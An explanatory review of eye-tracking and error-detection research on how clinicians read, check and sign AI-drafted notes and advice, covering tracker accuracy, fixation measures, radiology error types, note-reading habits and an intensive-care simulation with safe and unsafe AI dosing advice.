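# How clinicians read and check AI-generated output: evidence from eye-tracking and error-detection studies

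## What eye-tracking measures, and what it takes to catch an error

Doctors and nurses spend much of the working day writing visit notes, X-ray reports, discharge letters and replies to patients' messages. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write first drafts of all of these. Some work from the patient's record, while AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the visit note. The clinician reads, edits and signs the draft, and is then responsible for its content. Drafts contain mistakes, including hallucinations (statements that the source does not support) and omissions (relevant facts that the draft leaves out). Human review is the main safeguard against both.

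Suppose a clinician signs an AI-drafted letter with a wrong dose in the fourth paragraph. The signature doesn't show whether they read that paragraph, and neither does the time the letter was open, since they may have been on the phone. Some researchers use eye trackers to record where clinicians look. Others deliberately plant errors in the AI output and count how many remain after review. Eye tracking can show that the clinician's eyes reached the sentence with the wrong dose, and an error count can show that the dose went out uncorrected, but few studies use both methods.

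### From camera image to fixation

A reader's eyes move along a line of text in jumps called saccades. Between jumps, they take in detail during pauses called fixations, which usually last a fraction of a second.

Most trackers now in use film the eye, usually under infrared light. Software typically finds the pupil and the small reflection of the light on the cornea, and uses both to estimate where the person is looking. Nyström, Hooge and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3*, sort the equipment by how freely the head can move. A screen-based tracker stands at the monitor and works as long as the user's head stays within a limited space in front of it. It records a position on the screen, so researchers can easily look up what was there if the page stays still. Scrolling makes this harder because the same position holds different sentences at different moments.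 Tracking glasses hold the eye cameras and a camera that films the scene, so the wearer can walk round a bed or turn to a colleague. They record a position in the scene video, which shifts with every turn of the head, so the researcher has to work out, by hand or with image-recognition software, whether that position fell on the monitor, the patient or the infusion pump.

Trackers generally need calibration because the pupil does not point exactly where a person is looking, and the difference varies from person to person. The user looks at targets in known places, typically between one and thirteen, and the software fits its estimate to these. Another round of targets shows how far off the estimate still is. Nyström and colleagues put the error of most commercial screen-based trackers at around 0.5 degrees of visual angle. At a viewing distance of 60 cm, that is about 5 mm, roughly the spacing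 between lines of text on a computer screen. Eye-tracking glasses are less accurate. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, report offsets of 1.73 to 3.37 degrees for wearable trackers in one of their own experiments, which at the same distance would be 2 to 3.5 cm, or several lines. With glasses, a researcher can tell that a doctor looked at the monitor, but rarely which sentence the doctor looked at.

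Calibration also becomes less accurate over time. Glasses slip, people shift in their chairs, and a change in pupil size can shift the estimated gaze position by several degrees even when the eye hasn't moved. *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* describes a quick check between trials, in which the experimenter shows a single central dot and asks the participant to look at it. If the recorded gaze lands below the dot several times in a row, the calibration has drifted and needs repeating. This check is much harder to do on a ward round than in a laboratory.

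An eye tracker's sampling rate, the number of gaze positions it records per second, ranges from 30 to 2,000 Hz. At 30 Hz, the tracker records a position every 33 milliseconds. Fixations normally last longer than 100 milliseconds, so each produces about three positions close together, enough to tell which object someone looked at. Measuring the speed of saccades takes 200 Hz or more, because eye movements contain little signal above 100 Hz and a tracker must sample at twice the highest frequency it needs to capture. Spatial accuracy matters much more than sampling rate for determining whether a doctor looked at a particular sentence.

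The eye tracker produces a long list of gaze positions and times. A program then identifies fixations by applying a rule to the list, commonly a velocity threshold. Where gaze moves faster than, say, 30 degrees per second, the program marks a saccade, and it counts a slower stretch as a fixation if it lasts some minimum time, for example 60 milliseconds. The settings can change how many fixations are reported. Suppose gaze rests for 90 milliseconds, jumps 0.8 degrees in 20 milliseconds, and rests for another 90. A program that ignores jumps under 1 degree reports one fixation of 200 milliseconds. A program that counts the small jump reports two fixations of 90 milliseconds, or none if its minimum is 100 milliseconds. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, argue that the choice of program matters little if it is sensitive enough and uses sensible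 minimums for fixation duration (they suggest above 60 milliseconds) and jump size (above 1 degree). They add that many researchers use the default settings of commercial software without realising that they have a choice.

To link fixations to content, researchers define areas of interest, the regions of the screen or room where they count gaze. In a study of draft letters, an area might cover the whole draft, one paragraph, or the one sentence with the planted error. A smaller area shows more precisely what the person looked at, but its fixation data are less reliable. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* (Hooge, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) recommends a margin at least as large as the tracker's error. It also warns that an offset in text can cause two errors, because the fixation is missing from the words the person read and is counted in the neighbouring area. A minimum size it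 cites, 1 to 1.5 degrees, corresponds to two or three lines of ordinary text at 60 cm. Reading researchers avoid the problem by using single lines or very wide spacing. Clinical software has neither, so it is worth checking the method behind any claim that a doctor did or did not look at a particular sentence.

### What a long look means

Fixation count is the number of fixations in an area, and dwell time is the total time the reader spends looking there. Time to first fixation is the time from when the display appears until the reader first looks at the area. Rereading shows up as return visits to an area or backward eye movements within the text.

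The average time to first fixation leaves out everyone who never looked. In an example from Hooge and colleagues' guide to measures, 22 of 50 viewers reach one area after 1.33 seconds on average, and 12 of 50 reach another after 0.7 seconds. The second average is shorter, but fewer people looked at that area, so it is unclear which area draws the eye faster. They suggest using the time by which a fixed share of all viewers, such as half or a quarter, has looked. When the area contains a planted error, the people who never looked matter most, so a study that reports only the average among those who did leaves out its main result.

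Trackers also record pupil size and blinks. The pupil widens with mental effort, but it also responds to brightness, arousal and fatigue, and it appears smaller to the camera when the eye turns away. A doctor who looks from a dark X-ray viewer to a white page of text will show a large pupil change caused by brightness, not effort. Researchers use blink rate as a sign of fatigue or workload. Most trackers infer a blink from a gap of moderate length in the pupil signal, so gaps caused by poor tracking can be counted as blinks. Neither measure can identify a place in the text or show that someone noticed a particular mistake.

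Gaze is better evidence of what people missed than of what they took in. Hooge and colleagues note that searchers sometimes fixate their target, carry on searching, and come back to it later, so a fixation does not prove that the person noticed the item. But someone whose gaze never came near an item very probably did not take it in, especially if the item is text. Objects are harder to identify away from the point of gaze when similar objects surround them, and the letters in a paragraph are packed among other letters. If a good recording shows no fixation near the wrong dose, the reader almost certainly did not read it.

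A long dwell time is harder to interpret, because the reader may find the passage interesting, find it hard to follow, or be checking it against something else. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 eye-tracking studies, with 778 participants in all, that compared AI output with human-made, authentic or no-AI alternatives. One of them, an experiment by Abu-Rayyash and Lacruz, tested Arabic subtitles for a television episode. Viewers fixated subtitles from the AI model GPT-4o more often and for longer than subtitles by professional translators. They also remembered fewer facts and followed the story less well with the AI subtitles, so they looked longer because those subtitles were harder to use, not because they were more engaging.

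Across the 23 studies, the reviewers found no general pattern of people looking more, or less, at AI output, but some individual results bear on clinical review. Yao and colleagues studied people correcting machine translations, a task quite close to checking a draft against a record. With suggestions from GPT-4, participants looked less at the source text, especially when told to edit only lightly, and they did not finish any sooner. The study did not report translation quality, so it is unclear whether the reduced checking did harm. Zhou and Kawabata found that viewers looked longer at paintings they believed a human had made, whoever had actually made them. Beliefs about a text's origin could likewise change how people read it, so it matters whether researchers tell participants that a draft came from an AI system.

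Only one of the 23 studies tested radiologists, and none of the others dealt with clinicians at work. The samples were small, with a median of 30 people, and often consisted of students. Resulbegoviq and colleagues also checked how fully each study described its methods. The counts below leave out studies that gave only partial information.

| Item | Studies reporting it in full | Studies not reporting it |
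|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate | 14 | 8 |
| Calibration | 11 | 6 |
| Validation or drift check | 7 | 13 |
| Rule for detecting fixations or saccades | 9 | 12 |
| Numerical thresholds for that rule | 7 | 14 |

Fourteen of the 23 studies used fixation counts as an outcome, but only seven of the 23 gave the thresholds needed to reproduce such counts. Eighteen of the studies appeared in 2025 or 2026, after *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)* (2023) had listed sampling frequency, calibration, measurement uncertainty and data loss among the items every study should report. A missing detail does not prove that the researchers skipped the step, and the reviewers' main conclusions also held among the eight studies with the fullest reporting. However, small differences in fixation time between studies are probably not worth interpreting.

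### Looking, recognising, correcting

To catch a mistake in a draft, the reader has to look at it, recognise it as a mistake, and correct it. Radiologists have long divided their errors in a similar way. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes how Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that can be cancer, and sorted the missed nodules by how long the reader had looked at them. In a search error, the reader never fixated the nodule. In a recognition error, the reader fixated it briefly and moved on. In a decision error, the reader looked long enough to take it in but did not report it.

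According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, Kundel and Nodine counted a nodule as fixated if gaze came within 2.8 degrees of it, and used a gaze time of 600 milliseconds as the cut-off between recognition and decision errors. About 30% of the errors were failures of search, 25% of recognition and 45% of decision, so the radiologist had looked at the nodule in roughly 70% of the misses.

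The scheme is weakest at separating recognition errors from decision errors. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* argues that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single cut-off may misclassify many cases. The mix of error types also depends on the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* cites work on virtual flights through a 3D image of the colon in which search errors hardly occurred, and a study of chest CT scans in which decision errors were relatively rare. The finding that readers often look at the abnormalities they miss is better supported. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* summarises data in which readers looked for an average of 3.1 seconds at the nodules they fixated but did not report.

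The scheme needs some adjustment for text. A nodule differs at least faintly from the tissue around it, but a wrong sentence in a fluent draft looks exactly like a right one. A reader can tell that "takes 50 mg daily" is a mistake only by comparing it with the record, the conversation or their own knowledge. Recognition may therefore fail even more often here than on X-rays. Checking a draft also involves correction, a step the classic task hardly has. A radiologist who dismisses a nodule writes nothing about it, but a mistake in a draft stays in unless someone removes it, and a busy reader may notice a small one and leave it.

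An invented example shows how the losses add up. Say the clinician looks at 80% of the mistakes in a set of drafts, recognises half of those, and corrects 90% of the ones recognised. The share caught is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Out of 100 mistakes, the clinician corrects 36 and leaves 64. Of those 64, the clinician never looks at 20, looks at 40 without recognising them as mistakes, and recognises 4 but doesn't correct them. If the clinician looked at every mistake, the number corrected would rise only to 45. Recognising 80% of the mistakes they look at, instead of 50%, would raise it to about 58.

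Eye tracking directly measures only the 0.8, the share of mistakes that clinicians look at. Counting the planted errors that remain gives the 0.36, the share they fix. Researchers with both figures can divide 0.36 by 0.8 to calculate that clinicians fixed 45% of the mistakes they looked at. To separate recognition from correction, they would have to ask clinicians what they noticed or have them think aloud. With the count alone, researchers couldn't distinguish the clinicians in the original example from a group who look at 40% of the mistakes, recognise 90% of those and correct every one they recognise (0.4 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.36). That second group needs more time or a shorter draft, while the clinicians in the original example need help telling right sentences from wrong ones.

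Review time limits how much of a document a clinician can read. Adults silently read ordinary English prose at about 240 words a minute, so a 20-second review covers about 80 words. Eye-movement rates lead to a similar estimate. The eye moves three to five times a second, which makes 60 to 100 fixations in 20 seconds, and in reading each fixation covers roughly one word. Eighty words is a fifth of a 400-word letter. Reading the whole letter once would take 100 seconds, with no time to open the record and compare. Clinicians do not read at random, and one who goes straight to the medication list may well find the wrong dose within 20 seconds. But they cannot have read the rest of the letter, and researchers can establish this from review times alone, without an eye tracker.

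Omissions are harder to study with eye-tracking because the draft has no text to mark as an area of interest. If a draft discharge letter leaves out a penicillin allergy, a clinician could fixate every word and have no cue that anything was missing. To catch the omission, the clinician has to expect the allergy, either from memory or because the record is open alongside. If the record is open, a researcher can draw an area of interest around its allergy entry, and a fixation there shows at least that the clinician had the chance to notice. Researchers can't tell this from gaze on the draft alone, which is a limitation because omissions, as well as false statements, occur in visit notes drafted by AI scribes.

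### Acceptance, influence and distrust

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept automated output without looking for contrary information, or in spite of it. A doctor might sign an AI-drafted letter without opening the patient's record, or might open the record, see a different dose there and sign anyway, giving the AI output more weight than the evidence. The letter contains the same mistake in both cases, and only a gaze recording or a log of what the doctor opened can show which failure occurred.

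Reliance, the broader term, means acting on AI output, whether or not the person reports trusting it, and it is often appropriate. In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) use overtrust for relying on AI when it is wrong and disuse for not relying on it when it is right. A study that gives people only correct output, or only incorrect output, can measure just one of these. Trust questionnaires can't replace measures of reliance, because people sometimes rely on a system they report little trust in, or don't rely on one they report trusting. Peters and colleagues mention an experiment in which randomly generated heatmaps, presented as explanations, raised people's trust in the advice. The data could not show whether participants failed to notice that the advice was wrong or noticed and followed it anyway.

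Where advice comes as a number, researchers can calculate how far it moved someone:

influence of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 10 mg of a drug, an AI system then recommends 20 mg, and the doctor settles on 16 mg. The influence of the advice is (16 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.6, meaning the doctor moved 60% of the way towards it. A value of 0 means the advice changed nothing, 1 means the doctor adopted it in full, and a negative value means the doctor moved away from it. Whether 0.6 is good depends on whether 20 mg was safe, so it helps to show people both safe and unsafe advice, as one simulation with intensive care doctors did. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial plan, because the denominator is zero, and unstable when the two are close. It also requires an initial judgement, and a clinician who opens a finished draft has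 usually not written down what they would have said without it. For drafted letters and notes, researchers therefore count errors instead.

All of these measures record what people do in the end. Peters and colleagues wanted an earlier sign that a user senses an error, perhaps before the user can say so. They proposed that visual attention might show "healthy distrust", by which they mean a careful or sceptical stance towards AI output that stops short of rejecting it. In their example, a doctor who knows that mammograms of dense breasts are hard to interpret sees one that an AI system has classified as cancerous. The doctor might pay extra attention to the image because the label seems doubtful.

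To test this they used no eye tracker. Attention can shift while the eyes stay still, and they measured it through judgements of timing. Two coloured shapes stood on a screen, each flickered briefly, up to a tenth of a second apart, and the participant said which had flickered first. Accurate answers at short delays point to a high overall attentional capacity, C, which the model expresses as the number of such events a person could process per second. A tendency to pick one shape points to a larger share of attention for that shape, its weight w. If one shape flickers first by a delay of t seconds, the model gives the probability that the person names it as

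P = 1 − (1 − w) × e^(−C × w × t).

With no delay, this reduces to w. In the main experiment, 51 students also saw a label that sorted the shapes into type A or type B. The experimenters had written the labels and told the students so, but asked them to imagine an AI system had produced the labels. After each timing judgement, the students said whether the label was right for each shape.

If a doubtful label draws attention, the wrongly labelled shape should have had a weight above 0.5. Its weight was 0.50, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.51. The weight did depend on how hard a shape was to sort, but easier shapes got more attention, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Capacity fell slightly, from 112 per second when both labels were right to 106 when both were wrong, but the interval for the difference included zero and the researchers rate the evidence as anecdotal. By the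 formula, that drop would lower the share of correct answers at a delay of one sixtieth of a second from about 80% to 79%. A larger drop did not go with better judgement of the labels (the correlation was 0.04). The researchers also offered a button for putting off the decision, which gave participants a direct way to act on a doubt, but only 12 pressed it.

Sorting shapes against the clock, as the students did, is very different from checking a discharge letter, and the results might differ in a slower task with more at stake. But for now no good evidence supports the proposal, so researchers who want to know whether a clinician noticed an error still have to look at what the clinician did about it, or ask.

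## How doctors read notes written by people

Doctors skip parts of notes that their colleagues wrote, and did so long before AI systems drafted any. Misplaced trust in the AI system may therefore not be the only reason a doctor signs an AI-drafted note with a wrong dose in it. Most of the evidence concerns progress notes, the regular entries in which clinicians record how a patient is doing. A progress note usually contains the patient's own account, a medication list, vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, laboratory results, and an "impression and plan", where the writer says what they think is wrong and what they intend to do about it.

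### Ten hospitalists and three notes

In *What Do Physicians Read (and Ignore) in Electronic Progress Notes?* (2014), Brown, Marquard and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten hospitalists, doctors who care for hospital inpatients, as each read three electronic notes. Each doctor then gave a simulated handoff, the spoken summary for a colleague who is taking over. The researchers measured how long each doctor spent on each section and how fast they read it, compared the notes with the handoffs, and interviewed the doctors afterwards.

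The doctors spent the most time on the impression and plan, and read it very slowly. They read the medication list, vital signs and laboratory results very quickly, even when those sections held more content. Only 9% of what they said in the handoffs came from outside the impression and plan.

Reading rate matters here because a section can get little time simply by being short. A doctor who spends 15 seconds on a 300-word medication list can't have read all of it, because that would take 1,200 words a minute, five times the ordinary speed of silent reading. The same doctor might spend a minute on a 100-word plan, which is long enough to read it twice.

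The 9% is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems. Handoffs are mostly about diagnosis and plan, regardless of what the doctor has read, so a doctor might check the potassium, find it normal and not mention it. Another eye-tracking experiment, with seven readers and four patient cases, found that people read in widely varying ways, and that the time they spent on a section was unrelated to how much of their spoken summary came from it. Brown and colleagues also asked doctors to hand over a patient, which is a different task from checking a draft before signing it. They planted no errors in the notes, so their study doesn't measure how well doctors detect them.

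### When a glance is enough

Doctors who look at a list only briefly may still have read it, because a single sodium value may take only one fixation, while a sentence about why a patient is breathless takes several. In *Evaluation of eye tracking for a decision support application*, Visweswaran, King and colleagues (2021) collected relevant data while studying a different question. They wanted to know whether tracking doctors' gaze could replace the tedious work of asking them which parts of a record matter, so that software could learn to highlight those parts.

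Eleven critical care physicians reviewed the records of 178 intensive care patients with kidney or respiratory failure. For each patient, the physician first got to know the case, then reviewed a further 24 hours of data as if preparing for the morning round, while a tracker recorded their gaze. The physician then ticked the items relevant to the round. The researchers assumed that longer dwell time meant greater relevance and tried five ways of calculating it. They left out free-text notes and used only items with their own box on the screen, such as a laboratory test or a drug.

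The best methods agreed with the physicians' ticks on 69% of items. The physicians had ticked at most 53% of the items that any method marked as relevant, and no method found more than 48% of the items they ticked. They may have taken in the missed items at a glance, or the tracker may have assigned some of their gaze to a neighboring box. A short dwell time on a laboratory result is therefore poor evidence that a doctor ignored it. Conversely, Visweswaran and colleagues warn that seeing an item does not mean processing it.

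Their tracker was a Tobii EyeX, a cheap device sold for computer games, which records about 60 gaze positions a second. *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data* reports that it was nearly as accurate as a research-grade tracker on the same record software. Their errors differed by under 11 pixels, about 3 mm on an ordinary monitor. According to the paper, the EyeX can detect whether someone looked at a region of the screen but is unsuitable for capturing every fixation as a person reads a paragraph. A hospital could use one to learn whether doctors look at the laboratory panel before signing, but not whether they read the sentence with the wrong dose. The physicians also had to keep their heads still, which would be hard on a normal shift.

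### Reading more than one note

In *Challenges and Opportunities to Improve the Clinician Experience Reviewing Electronic Progress Notes* (2019), 23 residents (doctors in specialist training) reviewed four patient cases of nine notes each and summarised each case aloud. The researchers recorded the screen but did not track eye movements. They varied the order of the sections within the notes. The assessment and plan came last in some notes, as is traditional, and first in others, and some cases mixed the two orders from note to note.

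The residents spent 4.23 minutes per case scrolling, about 39% of their reading time. The whole review therefore took just under 11 minutes, or 72 seconds a note, which is enough to read about 290 words at ordinary speed if none of that time went to scrolling. They finished a case a minute sooner when the assessment and plan came first than with the traditional order, and 1.9 minutes sooner than with mixed orders. The researchers measured time and perceived workload, so the faster readers may have spent less time scrolling, or they may have stopped before they reached the lists.

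Every resident who answered the question on barriers named too much information in notes as a barrier. Fourteen said they start reading a note at the patient's account, and six said they start at the assessment and plan. This is consistent with the eye-tracking result, because readers can start with one section and spend more time on another.

### Searching for one fact

Doctors who skim a list in one situation may search the whole record in another. For *Clinicians' Visual Attention During Suicide Screening Encounters*, Alrefaei, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five primary care clinicians to see one simulated patient each. Results from CAT-MH, a computerised mental health test that covers depression and suicide risk, appeared as pop-up alerts and were also stored in the patient's record. The clinicians wore Argus eye-tracking glasses, which recorded where they were looking 120 times a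 second.

While using the record and talking to the patient, the clinicians spent 53% of their viewing time looking at the laptop and 47% looking at the patient. The laptop also received 57% of their fixations. These percentages exclude the physical examination and any gaze directed elsewhere, so they are not shares of the whole visit. The researchers treated the laptop as a single area of interest, so we can't tell from the percentages which parts of the record the clinicians read.

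The clinicians explained this themselves while watching a replay of their gaze straight after the visit. They said they looked through several sections of the record to check for signs of suicide risk. If a result wasn't where they expected it, they kept searching or paused the conversation with the patient. They put off talking about mental health until they had confirmed the result, even though an alert had already popped up. The study had only five clinicians and no comparison visits without the test results, so we can't tell how much of the laptop time the results caused. Still, these clinicians sought confirmation of an automated result when the stakes were high and they had a specific question.

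The purpose of the reading also shaped what doctors did in an earlier simulation. In *Using High-Fidelity Simulation and Eye Tracking to Characterize EHR Workflow Patterns*, Doberne, He and colleagues (2015) followed hospitalists as they admitted new patients. The doctors mostly viewed the same kinds of information, but followed two distinct workflows and spent more time writing the note than on anything else. Doctors who read to write a note have more reason to open the laboratory results than doctors who are listening for the plan.

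A much larger study, described in *Investigation of Information Overload in Electronic Health Records* (Khairat, 2025), tests whether doctors find what they need when the record gets more complicated. At four US medical centres, 53 physicians and 28 advanced practice providers (nurse practitioners and physician assistants) who worked in intensive care reviewed four simulated patients in their own hospital's record software. The reviews took place in a simulation laboratory or a private room set up like a hospital workspace. Two of the patients were fairly straightforward. The other two were critically ill and on ventilators, with many abnormal results and complicated medication. A Tobii Pro Fusion, a screen-based eye tracker that takes up to 250 images a second, recorded where the clinicians looked. After each review, the clinician answered five questions with the record still open, and each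 answer earned 1, 0.5 or 0 points.

All the answers were in the record, so a wrong answer means the clinician failed to find or understand the information. This makes the scores more useful here than the fixation counts, which researchers interpret in conflicting ways. Under Khairat's plan, the case with the fewest fixations counts as the one with the most overload, on the theory that few fixations mean lost concentration. Alrefaei and colleagues interpret more fixations on the record as a sign of heavier mental demand. A clinician who knows exactly where to look will also make few fixations, without being overloaded.

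The protocol appeared while the analysis was still under way, but its sample-size calculation is a useful guide to the smaller studies. Eighty people reviewing four cases each produce 320 reviews, but reviews by the same person resemble one another. If the correlation between them is 0.6, as the protocol assumes, the 320 reviews are worth about

320 / (1 + 3 × 0.6) = 114

independent ones. On the same assumption, the 30 readings that Brown and colleagues collected from ten hospitalists are worth about 14. That is enough to notice a large difference between the plan and the lists, but far too few to say how much attention doctors in general give to each section.

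### The case for skipping

Skipping parts of a note can be sensible. A doctor who prescribed a patient's drugs yesterday learns little from reading the same list today, and a good impression and plan section already includes the results that matter. Much of the text is also copied from elsewhere. HealthDay, a health news service, reported on an analysis of 23,630 hospital progress notes by 460 clinicians. Residents had copied 51.4% of their text and typed only 11.8% by hand. Hospitalists working without trainees had copied 47.9% and typed 14.1%, and their notes ran to about 5,000 characters. A note of that length has about 800 words and takes about three and a half minutes to read. A doctor with 15 patients would need most of an hour to read one such note for each, and about half of the text would be copied.

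This defence depends on the skipped parts being right, or on the reader learning the facts some other way. *Evaluation of Medication List Completeness, Safety, and Annotations* (Owen, Chang and colleagues, 2011) examined 253 medication lists in clinical documents that predate AI drafting. In 181 of them (72%), at least one drug lacked a dose, route or frequency. Three physician reviewers judged the gap potentially harmful in 47 lists (19% of the total). The section that hospitalists read quickly therefore often had defects even when people wrote it. A doctor who knows the patient can often fill in a missing dose from memory, but the doctor who needs the list may be one on the night shift who has never met the patient.

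AI drafting could also make doctors' habit of skipping copied medication lists riskier. When record software copies a list into a note, the drugs and doses normally match the original, so a doctor who trusts the original can reasonably skip the copy. When a language model rewrites the list for a discharge letter, it may drop a drug or change a dose. The new list looks much like a copied one, and doctors who have skipped copies for years without harm have had no reason to read such lists more carefully.

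### Why AI drafts need a human-written comparison

Doctors may miss an error in a list they routinely skip, whether a person or an AI wrote the list. None of the eye-tracking studies here tested this directly, because none planted errors in notes. But the possibility is likely enough to affect how an error count from AI drafts alone should be interpreted.

Measuring automation bias requires knowing how often doctors miss the same errors in notes written by people. Suppose researchers put one wrong dose into each of 100 AI-drafted notes, and doctors sign 60 of them without correcting it. Other doctors get the same wrong doses in 100 notes by colleagues and sign 55 without correcting them. AI authorship can then account for only about five of the 60 missed errors, and even those five could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points. Most of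 the missed errors come from how doctors read medication lists, so telling doctors to be more suspicious of AI would do little, but moving the doses into the plan might help a lot.

The right comparison depends on the question. To test whether a belief about authorship changes how carefully doctors check, researchers can give everyone the same text and tell half of them that an AI system wrote it and half that a colleague did. To test whether AI drafting makes signed notes safer or less safe, they need real AI drafts and real human-written notes, which differ in length, fluency and kinds of mistake. They also need to count the errors each kind of note starts with. If doctors miss 60% of the errors in both, but the AI drafts start with 20 errors per 100 notes and the human-written notes with 10, then 12 errors per 100 notes remain in the AI drafts and 6 in the human-written notes.

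If doctors miss 60 of 100 dangerous doses when reviewing AI drafts, a hospital can conclude that review is a poor safeguard for those drafts, even without data on how doctors review colleagues' notes. It needs to compare the two before claiming that the AI system caused the lapse, or that doctors would have caught the same error in a colleague's note.

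## Intensive care doctors shown safe and unsafe AI advice

Intensive care doctors usually examine a patient before they prescribe, so they can compare AI advice with a dose they already have in mind. This should make bad advice easier to catch than a wrong dose in a drafted letter. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded what doctors looked at and what they decided when given AI advice in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) later reported the decisions of all 38 doctors in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The eye-tracking results come from only the 19 doctors who had usable gaze recordings.

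### Two decisions for each patient

All the simulated patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Doctors treat the low pressure with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can kill, and nobody knows how to work out the best dose for an individual patient.

Each doctor saw six patients. The doctor walked into a room with a life-size mannequin in the bed, a monitor showing its vital signs, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave only standard answers. After examining the patient, the doctor told the nurse how much fluid and how much noradrenaline (a vasopressor) to give over the next hour. The doctor also rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion, or a second opinion if they were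 senior themselves.

A 60-inch television near the bed then showed the AI system's advice, which was also a dose of fluid and a dose of noradrenaline, with four explanations. The doctor said how far they agreed with the advice, and then said for a second time what doses they would give, how confident they were and whether they wanted help. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the advice.

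The researchers wrote the advice themselves and attributed it to an AI system that did not exist. They told the doctors that the system had performed well on past patients' records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. The first was always safe, so that doctors would begin with some trust in the system. The unsafe doses were extreme. One patient had infected, leaking heart valves, and the unsafe advice was to give a large dose of noradrenaline, which would have strained the heart further. Another was on a high and rising dose of the drug after bowel surgery, and the unsafe advice was to stop it. In a pilot, other intensive care doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

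The four explanations imitated those of real systems that learn dosing from past treatment records:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, by the system's own scoring
- the predicted change in short-term mortality if the dose changed
- the five patient measurements that counted most towards the advice
- the three past cases that had influenced it most

The explanations for each patient were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A doctor who studied them might have noticed that they fitted a dangerous dose badly, but none of them discussed that dose specifically. This makes the experiment a weak test of whether good explanations protect doctors from bad advice. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excludes simulated AI systems because real models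 and explanation methods have limits that simulated ones may not have.

The doctors wore Pupil Core tracking glasses, which they calibrated on a laptop and then on the television, from one and two metres away. The researchers used printed tags around the room to locate the chart, monitor, mannequin and screen in the video. At two metres, the offsets that Niehorster and colleagues reported for wearable trackers would be 6 to 12 cm. The television was about 130 cm wide with an explanation in each corner, so the researchers could probably tell which explanation a doctor was looking at, but not which line.

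### More fixations on dangerous advice

Doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times per scenario when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, a 37% difference (p = 0.002). Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation. The explanations received 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant.

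The fixation counts are surprisingly high. At the usual three to five fixations a second, 962 fixations would take between 3.2 and 5.3 minutes, but a whole scenario lasted only 5.4 minutes on average, including the examination before the advice appeared. The average fixation on the mannequin lasted 135 milliseconds, and fixations elsewhere were about as long, so the software may have split longer pauses into several fixations. If it did so equally for safe and unsafe advice, the comparison still holds, but the counts don't measure how many separate things a doctor read.

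Each doctor saw both kinds of advice, but the researchers compared the two with an independent t-test, which treats the measurements as if they came from two separate groups of people. The published averages and intervals suggest that the test used one average per doctor for each kind of advice. In that case, the standard error of the difference is

√((218² + 236² − 2 × r × 218 × 236) / 19),

where 218 and 236 are the standard deviations for unsafe and safe advice, and r is the correlation between a doctor's two averages. An independent test assumes that r is 0, which gives a standard error of 74. But people who look around a lot with one patient probably do so with the next. If r were 0.5, the standard error would fall to 52 and the evidence for a difference of about 260 fixations would be stronger. The choice of test is therefore unlikely to have created the main result.

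It may also have hidden a difference in how much doctors looked at the explanations. If r is 0, the published intervals imply that doctors made 19 more fixations on the explanations when the advice was unsafe, with a range from about −4 to 42. The low end would mean they looked at the explanations slightly less when the advice was unsafe, and the high end over 50% more. If r is 0.5, the range narrows to about 3 to 35, which excludes zero. The papers don't give r, so readers can't tell whether a paired test would have found that unsafe advice drew more attention to the explanations.

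Earlier versions were more definite than the 2024 article. The 2023 workshop abstract, *Eye-tracking of clinician behaviour with explainable AI decision support*, states that attention to the explanations "does not differ" between safe and unsafe suggestions. *Clinical Evaluation Framework Using Behavioural & Visual Attention Read-Outs for Explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, preprint, July 2023) more carefully reports no significantly higher attention. The 2024 article added a calculation showing that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference. All three nevertheless question whether explanations can protect patients from bad advice. That doubt may be justified, but this comparison gives it little support.

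Nagendran and colleagues also calculated the influence of the advice, meaning how far each doctor's dose moved towards it. They found no strong link between influence and the number of fixations, for either drug or either kind of advice. They contrast this with an experiment on spatial reasoning by Cao and Huang, in which people who spent a larger share of their gaze on an AI recommendation agreed with it more often. At Imperial, doctors usually rejected the advice they looked at most, so people can look at AI output for a long time whether they accept or reject it.

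### Usefulness ratings and blinks

After the experiment, the doctors rated the usefulness of each of the four types of explanation on a scale from 0 to 4. For each type, the researchers found no correlation between a doctor's rating and how often the doctor had fixated on it. With 19 doctors, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak or moderate one.

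The mismatch between ratings and gaze was clearest for the past cases. Doctors gave explanations in general an average rating of 3.2, but gave the past cases only 1.4. Yet they looked at the past cases more than at any of the other three explanations, relative to the space each took up in their view. The past cases also contained a lot of text, while the list of important measurements was mostly a graphic. Doctors may have both looked at the past cases for longer and disliked them because they took longer to read. Similarly, viewers in the subtitle experiment spent more time on the AI subtitles because they were harder to use.

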